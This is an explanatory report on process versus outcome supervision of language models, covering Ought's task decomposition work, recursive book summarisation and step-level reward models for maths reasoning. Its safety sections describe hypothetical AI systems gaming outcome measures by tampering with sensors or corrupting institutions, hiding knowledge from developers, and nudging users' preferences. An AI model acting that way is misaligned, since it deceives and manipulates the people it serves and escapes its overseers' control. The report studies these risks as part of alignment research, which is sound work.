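# Supervising how a task is split and supervising the written reasoning: two meanings of process supervision

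## What a supervisor can grade besides the answer

Process supervision means training and checking an artificial intelligence system with feedback on how it reaches a result, whereas outcome supervision uses feedback on the final result alone. The distinction matters most for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they now write out long reasoning before they answer and developers often link many runs of a model to do one job.

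Researchers use the phrase "process supervision" for two practices. In one, a supervisor checks how a task is split into smaller tasks and the result of each. In the other, the supervisor grades, line by line, the reasoning that a single model writes on its way to an answer. Because the phrase is ambiguous, a careful writer says what the supervisor grades.

### Calls, tokens and rewards

A language model takes in and produces text in small chunks called tokens. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the lengthened text to produce the next. A call is one such run, from one input to one finished output. A call has only the text that a user, a developer or another program puts into it, so nothing carries over from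 an earlier call unless one of them passes it on.

A model's output depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes. Much of the training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. A later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can come from a short program that compares the answer with a reference, from a person, or from a reward model, a second model trained to estimate how good an output is. The algorithm has no other information about quality at this stage, so an output with a flaw that the scorer misses gets the same reward as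 a flawless one.

Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces within a single call before its answer. A step is one part of this text, usually a line. Writing out the steps improves performance on many reasoning tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to systems that use more computing power to produce this text. Users do not always see it. OpenAI notes that its reasoning models can output reasoning tokens that do not appear in the answer.

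### Grading the end and grading the way there

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions for written reasoning. Outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, while process-based approaches supervise each step, including the last one, which states the result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the same contrast as rewarding each correct step versus rewarding only the correct final answer.

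Answers are much easier to grade than steps. Grade-school word problems have whole-number answers, so a program can check them by comparing digits. Steps can't be checked this way, so for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label each line of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The ease of checking answers partly explains where outcome supervision has worked well. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and progress is greatest in domains where answers are easy to verify.

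The terms for supervising a task split across several model calls come from Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. A decomposition divides a task into subtasks, each done by its own model call or person, and includes a rule for combining the results. Ought's *Factored Cognition* is named for the general idea of breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Outcome supervision here means end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together to raise one score on the final result. Process supervision means judging each part by whether it does its own job. Ought treats these as two ends of a spectrum and expects most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

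### One question, done two ways

The discussion uses one invented example throughout. A clinical trial enrols 240 people and splits them evenly between a pill and a placebo. Eighteen people drop out of the pill group and 12 drop out of the placebo group. How far apart are the two completion rates?

A single call with written reasoning might produce this:

1. The trial enrolled 240 people in two equal groups, so each group had 120.
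2. In the pill group 18 left, so 120 − 18 = 102 finished.
3. In the placebo group 12 left, so 120 − 12 = 108 finished.
4. The completion rates are 102/120 = 85% and 108/120 = 90%.
5. The rates are 5 percentage points apart.

A developer could also divide the work among three calls:

| Call | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | The trial report, and the question how many people each group had | 120 and 120 |
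| Dropouts | The trial report, and the question how many people stopped treatment in each group | 18 and 12 |
| Computation | Only the four numbers above, and the formula for a completion rate | 85%, 90%, 5 points apart |

The computation call does the recomposition: it turns the results of the subtasks into an answer.

The split is more than two lines of arithmetic need. It makes more sense when the trial report is thirty pages long and the relevant numbers are in different sections. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a harder version of this task. The models had to read reports of real trials, name the groups, and describe how well the participants in each group kept to the treatment. Only 56 of the 135 groups in the test set had any such information, so much of the work was finding out whether the report gave a figure at all.

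One arrangement can contain the other. Reppert and colleagues also studied the task of working out whether a trial used a placebo. They used one model call for each paragraph of the paper and told the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A supervisor could grade how the task was split, the reasoning written in each call, or both.

### A fault in the chain and a fault in the split

Suppose the single chain mixes up the groups. Its second line has 12 people leaving the pill group, and its third has 18 leaving the placebo group. The rates come out as 90% for the pill and 85% for the placebo, and the last line still reads 5 points. A program that checks the final answer would mark this as correct, so the chain would get full reward in training. Anyone who used the reasoning would believe that people on the pill were more likely to finish, when the opposite is true.

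Only a grader who checks the steps against the trial report can catch this. One of Uesato and colleagues' two main measures, the trace error rate, covers such cases. It is the share of problems with a correct final answer where the reasoning contains at least one incorrect step. They kept it separate from the final-answer error rate because bad reasoning is simple to throw out when it leads to a wrong answer, but much harder to find when the answer is right. Lightman and colleagues met the same difficulty in training an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will reach the correct final answer. Their automatic grader counted solutions as correct when faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer.

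The three-call version has a different weakness, which is that its answer can be wrong even when every call is correct. Suppose the 18 and the 12 are people who stopped treatment partway, and another paragraph of the report mentions six more people in the pill group who withdrew before their first dose. The group-size call correctly returns 120 and 120, the dropout call returns the number who stopped treatment in each group, as instructed, and the computation call makes no arithmetic errors. But only 96 of the 120 people assigned to the pill finished, so the true completion rate is 80% and the gap is 10 points. The calls miss this because nobody wrote one to count people who left before the first dose.

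A reader who knows that some people never took a dose also needs to know how the report counted them. If the six were already among the 18, then 102 of the 120 people assigned to the pill finished, and the 85% figure is correct. As a share of the 114 who took at least one dose, the same 102 people make up 89.5%, and the gap to the placebo group shrinks to half a point. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used standard for reporting trials, recommends giving separate counts for each group of the people assigned to a treatment, the people who received it and the people who completed it. If an analysis leaves out people who did not get some minimum amount of the treatment, the guidance recommends stating that minimum.

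A similar case appears in the material that Reppert and colleagues published. One of the prompts they tried includes a worked example from a trial of pulsed electromagnetic field therapy. Of the 108 patients who started treatment, nine dropped out, and the worked answer gives a completion rate of 99/108, or 91.7%. The excerpts in the same prompt also mention eight participants who withdrew earlier and are not among the 108. Including them would make the rate 99/116, or about 85%. The 91.7% is a fair completion rate for people who started treatment. Whether it is also fair for everyone assigned to a treatment depends on when those eight left, which is unclear from the excerpts.

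Checking the final answer catches the missing question, provided that somebody has the right answer for comparison, but it misses the swapped groups. Checking each part catches the swap, but it catches the omission only if the supervisor also looks at the list of questions and notices that one is missing. A single chain can leave out the question about early withdrawals as easily as a split can, but in a split the developer fixes the list in advance, so the same gap affects every trial report that goes through the program.

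### The choices inside "process" and "supervision"

This report has not yet specified what the supervisor checks or when. Reppert and colleagues found that the literature is also loose about what "process" and "supervision" mean, and an appendix to their paper gives a taxonomy. By "process" they mean the explicit reasoning a language model uses to reach an answer, whether a chain of written steps or a series of calls to the model. In their taxonomy, processes differ along four dimensions.

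*Causality* is about how the pieces of reasoning connect and whether the answer uses them. In the single chain above, line 4 appears to follow from lines 2 and 3, but a reader cannot verify that the model needed those lines to arrive at 5 points. The computation call, by contrast, receives four numbers and no trial report, so its answer has to come from those numbers. If the developer also gave the call the whole report, it could work out an answer directly from the report, and the two earlier results might not affect it.

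*Content* is what the reasoning is for. The reasoning may bring in more material, such as further sections of a long paper. It may also use an outside tool, such as a web search between calls, or apply several criteria or lines of argument to one question. The group-size and dropout calls bring in more material. Most of the decompositions in *Iterated Decomposition* likewise helped because they let the model make better use of a long text.

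The *designer* is whoever decides how the pieces fit together. That can be the developer, the user, the model, or a mixture, as when a developer supplies a list of possible subtasks and the model picks from it. With written reasoning, the model largely designs its own process as it writes. In the three-call version, the developer designed the process, so the developer is the person to ask about the missing question.

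*Purpose* can be better performance on the main task, a process that reflects how one ought to reason, or a process that is easier to supervise. A process can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, Reppert and colleagues combined two branches, both modeled on how they read papers. One identified the trial's groups and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. The other checked each paragraph for evidence of a placebo and pooled the results. The record of individual calls showed that nearly all of the improvement came from the paragraph branch.

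In the same taxonomy, "supervision" means checking the outputs or behaviour of the individual pieces. It varies along three dimensions, one of which is the *goal*. The goal can be to repair the design, as when a developer runs the three calls on fifty trial reports, finds that early withdrawals keep going missing, and adds a fourth question. It can be to catch an error during a run, as when someone compares the 18 and the 12 with the trial report before the numbers go to the computation call. It can be to decide whether to trust the result, as when a doctor looks over the intermediate figures after the run before accepting the 5 points. Or it can be to train the model, which gets a reward for each correct piece.

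The remaining dimensions are the *supervisor*, who may be the developer, the user or a language model, and the *availability of ground truth*, meaning whether the supervisor has the correct answer to the task. A supervisor without the answer has nothing to compare the work against and can judge the process only by its logic and consistency, which is much harder.

The experiments fall in different places on this grid. In *Iterated Decomposition*, the developer supervises to repair the design. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues wanted a training signal, so they had annotators judge the steps of model-written solutions and used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores whether the steps written so far are correct. All three are the same on the last dimension, because the supervisors had the right answers. Ought's argument for process supervision relies heavily on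 tasks where nobody has the answer, such as forecasts over decades, and the experiments are at best indirect evidence for those tasks.

In these experiments, the two practices compare as follows:

| | Supervising how the task is split | Grading the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor grades | The list of subtasks, the way their results combine, and what each call returns | Each step that one model writes within one call |
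| Who grades | The developer | Human annotators, then a process reward model that learns from their labels |
| When | While building the program, after each round of test runs | After the model has written its steps, to train a model or to pick the best of many solutions |

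## The case for supervising how the task is split

Checking every part of a divided task takes more work than checking the answer. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue that the extra work is worthwhile.

### Ought's argument

People often trust a result without having seen similar results turn out well. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose minerals carry traces of the earth's past magnetic field. In both cases the confidence comes from the reasoning behind the result, and Ought wants AI systems that people can trust in the same way.

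Part of the argument is that training on outcomes requires outcome data, which for some important tasks is very expensive to collect or doesn't exist yet. The long-term consequences of a vaccine take decades to appear, which is far too slow for a training signal. Government policy, institutional planning and research on AI safety have the same problem. It is much easier to collect data on whether people keep watching a video, whether a short conversation changed someone's mind, or whether a new molecule is toxic. Ought worries that AI will improve quickly at tasks with fast feedback and slowly at the tasks that would help people handle AI well.

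The proposed remedy is to split a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or judge them. Ought gives the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. They first clarify what benefit they hope for, then search for studies. For each study they ask whether the participants resembled them, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail, summarise the rest, and if nothing is left they relax the question and search again. A supervisor can judge each step today, without waiting to see whether the supplements help. Ought admits this process is far from great.

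The example is also easier than the tasks that motivate the argument. A literature review can use studies in which researchers gave people iron and measured the outcomes. A forecast for the next thirty years has no such studies. Ought calls the reduction to short, independently meaningful tasks the fundamental problem to solve, but the essay gives no evidence that forecasting or policy can be reduced this way.

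Another part of the argument is that systems learn to game outcome measures. Developers can't write down a goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so they train on something they can measure. Ought points out that such measures don't fully separate things that are good from things that seem good. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, training will eventually lead it to do so. Ought instead proposes what it calls "safety by construction", in which people understand the role of each part of a system and have reasons to think the part will fill it. Ought argues that this kind of gaming may not arise when there is no score on the final result to raise.

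When the parts of a split task are themselves trained, the reward for each part still measures a result, only a smaller one. If human ratings train a model to write search queries, the model can learn to write queries that look good to the raters. Splitting the task leaves less room for the model to exploit the ratings, because the rater judges a short piece of work and the reward doesn't depend on what later happens in the world. Some room remains, and how much depends on how well the raters can judge each piece.

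Finally, a neural network computes with large arrays of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Ought argues that people can better tell what each part of a system is doing if developers limit the amount of this computation and the amount of unreadable information that passes between parts. The danger is that a model could hide extensive knowledge from its developers, which Ought compares to developing new branches of science that people can't follow. The risk is lower when a model has less computation and memory to work with.

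Dividing a system into parts with sensible names isn't enough for this. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one part that represents the position, another that predicts the next state, and a third that estimates how good a state is. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the second part does not have to predict anything a person would recognise as the next position. The supervisor has to check that each part does the job it is named for.

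Ought credits these ideas mostly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. The ideas grew out of a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). In that method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The method discards the split after training, so the trained model need not follow it, whereas Ought wants to keep the split in the system that people use.

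### Improving a split one failure at a time

Reppert and colleagues at Ought developed a procedure from this argument, called iterated decomposition. They used it on programs that answer questions about scientific papers, as part of their work on Elicit. One task was to find out whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Researchers need to know this because a placebo can keep participants from guessing which group they are in, which usually makes the trial's evidence stronger.

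The developer begins with a minimal split, which here had two parts. A small ranking model picked the paragraph of the paper that seemed most relevant, and a larger language model answered the question from that paragraph. The larger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, could handle 4,096 tokens in one call, including its answer. That is roughly 3,000 words, so a full paper usually didn't fit, and the program had to select what the model would read.

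Next, the developer runs the program on papers for which the right answers are known. Two paid workers each wrote answers for these papers, and someone at Ought decided on the final version, often after substantial changes. The minimal split was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials, and it described the placebo correctly in 25% of the 20 trials that had one.

The developer then inspects the trace, a record of every call in the run with its exact input and output. Ought built a free tool for this, the Interactive Composition Explorer, which displays the calls as a tree that the developer can open branch by branch. When an answer is wrong, the developer can tell from the trace whether the program picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

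In the placebo task, the program failed at choosing the right paragraph. All 14 trials it got wrong did have a placebo, and each time it had missed the paragraph that made this clearest. In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis, for example, it picked a results paragraph that mentioned "the placebo group", but the sentence explaining that this group received dextrose in water was elsewhere in the paper.

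The developer then refines the failing part, for example by splitting it further, giving it more text, asking for written reasoning, or rewording the prompt. Reppert and colleagues replaced the single choice of paragraph with the two branches described in the previous section, one about the trial's groups and one that answered the question for each paragraph. A fixed rule combined the paragraph answers: if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, the result was no; otherwise, one paragraph that indicated a placebo was enough for a yes. To describe the placebo, the new program compared paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones and answered from several of them together.

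After each change the developer runs the test cases again, and repeats the cycle until the program performs well or the time and computing budget run out. These were the results on the test sets:

| Task | Test items | Minimal split | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did each group keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
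| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The third row is the adherence task from the previous section. The minimal split made 64 errors. In 51 of them it wrongly answered that the paper gave no information, each time because it had chosen the wrong paragraph. To fix this, Reppert and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" for each paragraph, and kept the paragraphs where that probability was low. The share of relevant paragraphs that the program found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy rose to 61%. Adding worked examples by experts to the prompt raised accuracy to 70%, mostly because the examples showed how much detail an answer should have.

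The last row shows a test of whether the result carries over to another subject. Reppert and colleagues applied the method that had worked best for adherence to 100 questions from QASPER, without designing anything new. QASPER is a set of about 5,000 questions that specialists in language processing asked and answered about papers in their field.

### How much of the gain came from splitting

The results in the same paper are less impressive than the table suggests. Reppert and colleagues also wrote a simple keyword rule, with no language model, to decide whether a trial used a placebo. It answered no if the paper contained a term like "open-label", yes if it contained a word like "placebo", and no otherwise. The rule was right for 94% of the trials. On 48 trials, the difference between 94% and 98% is two trials. The rule did much worse at describing the placebo, with 10% correct, and Reppert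 and colleagues expected it to fail on adherence, which papers discuss in many different words. So the elaborate split was worth having for the harder question of describing the placebo, where it got 13 of 20 descriptions right and the minimal split got 5.

They also tried a single call that contained as much of the paper as would fit. It scored 69% on the first question, worse than the keyword rule, and 30% on the second. For descriptions, the gap between the single call and the final program was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Models can now read much longer texts in one call, so a comparison with a model that could see only part of the paper is weak evidence about them.

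Only the placebo program gained much from a finer split. The final adherence program still had its original two parts, one to choose paragraphs and one to answer, and both had improved. Reppert and colleagues tried adding a call that looked at all the chosen paragraphs together and removed the unnecessary ones, and another that rewrote each paragraph to include missing context. Each addition lowered adherence accuracy from 61% to 54%, although both helped somewhat with the easier task of naming the trials in a paper. The trace helped the developers find the weak part, but the fix was often a better prompt or a better way of choosing text.

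The trace also shows why the branch about the trial's groups added almost nothing to the first placebo result. Whenever that branch found a group that looked like a placebo group, a follow-up call checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. The call returned "yes", and the branch then returned "unclear". In the published example, the call returned "yes" even though the placebo bottle had the same label as the antibiotic under test. The final rule ignored an "unclear" from one branch if the other returned "yes", so the mistake didn't affect the result.

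The developers found this fault by reading the intermediate results, but the faulty call was still in the final program. They had no pressing reason to fix it, because the final answers were right.

Reppert and colleagues had the correct answers throughout this work. Keeping a change because more final answers come out right is using outcome feedback, with a person in place of the training algorithm. That person can at least say what each change was for, and each call keeps a job that a reader can understand. But the procedure as Reppert and colleagues carried it out can't be used on a thirty-year forecast, because the test cases would have no answers.

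A developer might instead design the split on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them. The QASPER result gives some support for this. Choosing paragraphs by the new test raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, without any QASPER answers in the program. But the rest of the gain came from adding worked examples, which were QASPER questions with expert answers. Moving from medical papers to computer science papers is also a much smaller change than moving from papers to the distant future.

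It is also unclear how independent the test sets were. Reppert and colleagues describe them as held out, which normally means that the developers didn't use them in designing the programs. But they analysed 14 placebo errors and 64 adherence errors, exactly the numbers that the minimal split made on the test sets. They may have done this analysis only after finishing the design, but if it guided the design, the final scores are probably somewhat too high.

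### Training the model on each subtask

In their final programs, Reppert and colleagues changed the program around the language model and left its weights alone. Supervising a split can also provide rewards for training the model itself. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used such rewards in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* to train models to summarize whole books, mostly novels. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, while the models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens.

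A fixed algorithm split each book, so nobody had to design the splits by hand. It cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The algorithm then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages at the lowest level and about 20 summaries at the next. The input for each summary also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give the model some context from earlier in the book.

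For each subtask, a labeller saw the same text as the model, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of model-written summaries higher up. Labellers sometimes wrote a summary themselves to give the model an example to imitate. At other times they compared two of the model's summaries and chose the better one, based on whether it covered the important points, was accurate and made sense. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and its scores were then used to train the summarising model with reinforcement learning.

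Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately, so the quality of the whole-book summary did not affect the rewards for the summaries below it. They also told labellers to judge a summary only against its direct input. If a low-level summary wrongly said that a character had died, a higher-level summary that repeated the error would count as accurate.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against all the book text it covered, with the lower-level summaries as an aid. They settled for the simpler arrangement because their models could not read enough text at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labellers' work harder.

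Splitting the task saved labellers a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a labeller more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took more than another hour. Together, these took over 50 times as long as one subtask. In the time needed for 100,000 judgements and written examples on subtasks, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole books for comparison and thought it would probably have been infeasible with simple methods.

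They tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the models had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got as well. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like a list of events.

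Training on more parts of the split task didn't clearly help. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combines them did about as well as one trained at every level. The last and most extensively trained of the large models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues looked for a reason but had no good explanation.

These experiments come closer to testing Ought's argument than the Elicit case studies do, because the model was trained without judgements from anyone who had read the whole book. Such readers rated the summaries only in the final test. Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than for any of the subtasks, because errors from every level end up in the final text. This is a warning for tasks that have no such readers, since a supervisor who saw only the subtask ratings would have thought the system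 better than it was.

### What a split controls and what it leaves hidden

A decomposition controls what each call receives. In the book summaries, the call that summarises chapter three has no access to chapter thirty. The program also sets the order of the calls and requires certain intermediate results before the next call can start. Ordinary code around the model enforces all of this, whether or not the model follows instructions.

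Splitting the task leaves steps that a reader can follow. Wu and colleagues note that when a book summary contains an isolated fact, a person can trace it down through the lower summaries to the original passage. Likewise, the paragraph branch in Ought's placebo program records what each paragraph contributed. When Reppert and colleagues instead put as much of the paper as possible into one call, they couldn't tell which part the answer was based on. Whether the last call actually relied on the results it received is a separate question, covered in a later section.

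The trace doesn't show what happens inside a call. It records one call's answer, that participants could tell an antibiotic from an identically labelled placebo, but not why the model produced that answer. Byrnes makes this objection in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), using the example of an AI that has to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI alternates between printing an item of its plan and thinking. Each item is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, even though the printed items look like a process that people can supervise.

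Byrnes reads Ought's version of process supervision as depending on a limit to this hidden thinking, and he is open to the idea that a language model can do only a limited amount of it before producing the next piece of text. But splitting a task doesn't by itself set such a limit. In another version of process supervision that Byrnes examines, an AI could think for five hours between outputs in a way nobody could follow, as long as it had no access to the outside world during that time. So a developer who wants the protection Ought describes has to keep each call small as well as split the task.

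The split can also leave out context that no call can detect is missing. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the call that summarised the passage didn't have that context and described the request as one for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues expect the same difficulty with mystery novels, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end.

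They suggest that a model could learn how to divide a book, which might help with some of these cases. They are less hopeful about a novel in which love or resentment builds up through small details spread over many chapters. Each detail may be too minor to appear in its chapter's summary, so the call that writes the final summary may never receive them.

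## The case for grading each written step

A supervisor who splits a task can read what each call returns, but not how the model arrived at it. If the model writes out its reasoning, the supervisor can also grade each step. Researchers who favour this want models to reach correct answers through correct reasoning, and to learn from the exact step where a solution went wrong.

### From a marked mistake to a score

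Uesato and colleagues showed annotators problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, each with a reference solution and a model's solution. They asked the annotators to mark the first step in the model's solution with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After discarding the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others, and problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

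These labels train a process reward model, which takes a problem and the first *t* steps of a solution and estimates the probability that all *t* steps are correct. An outcome reward model takes the same input and estimates the probability that the solution will reach the right answer. Its labels come from the program that checks the final answer. Every step in a solution gets the same label, so a correct first step is labeled bad if the final answer is wrong.

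The two methods label the chain that swaps the dropout numbers very differently. An annotator who checks it against the trial report marks the second step as wrong, because 12 people left the placebo group, not the pill group. Step 1 then counts as correct and steps 2 to 5 as incorrect. The program compares 5 with 5 and labels all five steps correct.

A reward model can then rank solutions. In a procedure known as best-of-N, the developer has a language model write many solutions to one problem and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Suppose such a model gives the first step of the swapped chain 0.99 and the second 0.10. The chain then can't score above 0.099. A correct chain with 0.97 on each of its five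 steps scores about 0.86. An outcome reward model that had learned its labels perfectly would give both chains the same high score, since both end in 5.

Uesato and colleagues ranked solutions a little differently. They sampled 96 solutions per problem, added the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and took the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

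### Training the model on the scores

The scores can also train the model that writes the solutions. Uesato and colleagues did this in up to five rounds. In each round they used a search to find better solutions than the model usually wrote, and then trained the model to imitate them.

To train on final answers, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and kept only those with the right answer. To train on an outcome reward model, they kept the full solution with the highest score. To train on a process reward model, they treated each step as an episode, meaning a complete attempt with its own reward. The language model wrote 96 candidates for the first step, and they kept the one with the highest score. They repeated this for each following step until the model gave an answer or reached 15 steps. Later steps could not change the score that selected an earlier one.

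Uesato and colleagues make a safety argument for grading each step that is similar to Ought's. They imagine an assistant that learns to maximise the total satisfaction its users report, and so might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its own, the assistant could still influence their later preferences, but it would not be rewarded for doing so. The experiments can't test this argument because arithmetic problems offer no opportunity for such manipulation.

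### Results on grade-school problems

GSM8K comes with human-written solutions, and training a model to imitate them is another form of process supervision because it supervises every step. The table shows the main comparisons. "Final answers" means that the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt and then learned from checks on its final answers. The last column is the trace error rate, the share of correct answers whose reasoning has at least one wrong step.

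| What the model learned from | How one of 96 solutions is chosen | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
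| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process and outcome supervision perform similarly when judged by final answers, but outcome supervision needs much less human-provided text. A final answer takes one to four tokens per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds.

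The two methods differ more in the reasoning behind their right answers. Uesato and colleagues stress that 12.4% of right answers came with faulty reasoning in their best result from training on final answers, compared with 3.8% for training on step scores. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and then multiplied to get the right answer, 12. Training never penalised such a sentence, because only the final answer was checked.

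The difference between the two rates is less certain than it looks. Annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers per model, so 12.4% and 3.8% correspond to about 25 and 8 solutions, and the annotators often disagreed. The rates are 2.1% and 0.5% for mistakes that both annotators saw, and 22.8% and 7.1% for mistakes that at least one of them saw.

The table also has an exception to the claim that training directly on final answers leaves a high trace error. A model that first imitated the human-written solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%. Imitating good examples first may have mattered as much as the step scores. The process reward model did not learn from step labels alone either, because its training began from the weights of an outcome reward model to make up for the small number of labelled solutions.

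The most surprising finding was that, on solutions with human step labels, the outcome reward models' predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels they were trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer internally and checking the solution against it. That would explain why training on an outcome reward model's scores cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

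They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer. The swapped dropout numbers are an exception, because swapping the two groups doesn't change the size of the difference. Where such exceptions are common, outcome labels would teach the reward model to accept wrong steps.

The scores could also be used to decide when a model should decline to answer. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 14.1% of problems wrong when the process reward model chose among its solutions. When it could decline the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error on the rest fell to 2.7%, a factor of five. For the model that had learned only from final answers, error fell by a factor of three.

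### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and far more labels. They used MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators saw the correct answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but added nothing or was ambiguous, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step.

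Most solutions in the collection were chosen because they were wrong. Solutions with obvious mistakes are of little use for training a reward model, so the researchers looked for solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The researchers repeated this search ten times, retraining the model on the new labels each time. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that one label from a solution selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels from randomly chosen solutions.

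They then had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions increased. Unlike the process reward model, the outcome reward model also did slightly worse on the easiest fifth of the problems when it had more solutions to choose from, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to get a high score.

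The gap also held on 234 questions from recent exams, which were too new to have been in the training data:

| Exam | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

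One problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 solved it about once in a thousand attempts, but the process reward model still picked a correct solution from the pool. The reward model also made mistakes. In another problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the problem asks for the probability that both bags end up with their original contents. The reward model gave a high rating to a solution that counted five favourable cases out of 30. There are ten, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the same colour to choose from.

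The large reward models had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels, which came from either the large process reward model or answer checks. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. They argue that a wrong answer on a hard problem carries little information because most attempts contain an error somewhere, while a step label locates the error and confirms that the steps before it were correct.

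*Let's Verify Step by Step* presents its results as consistent with the earlier study. Its data suggest that a few step labels and many outcome labels lead to similar results, as in the earlier study's GSM8K experiments, and that step labels lead to better results when there are more of them.

### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

When OpenAI announced these results, it also argued that process supervision has safety benefits. It said the method directly trains the model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", because each step receives its own feedback, and that people can more easily interpret the result. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Here the model trained with process supervision solved more problems, so OpenAI described the tax as negative, at least in mathematics.

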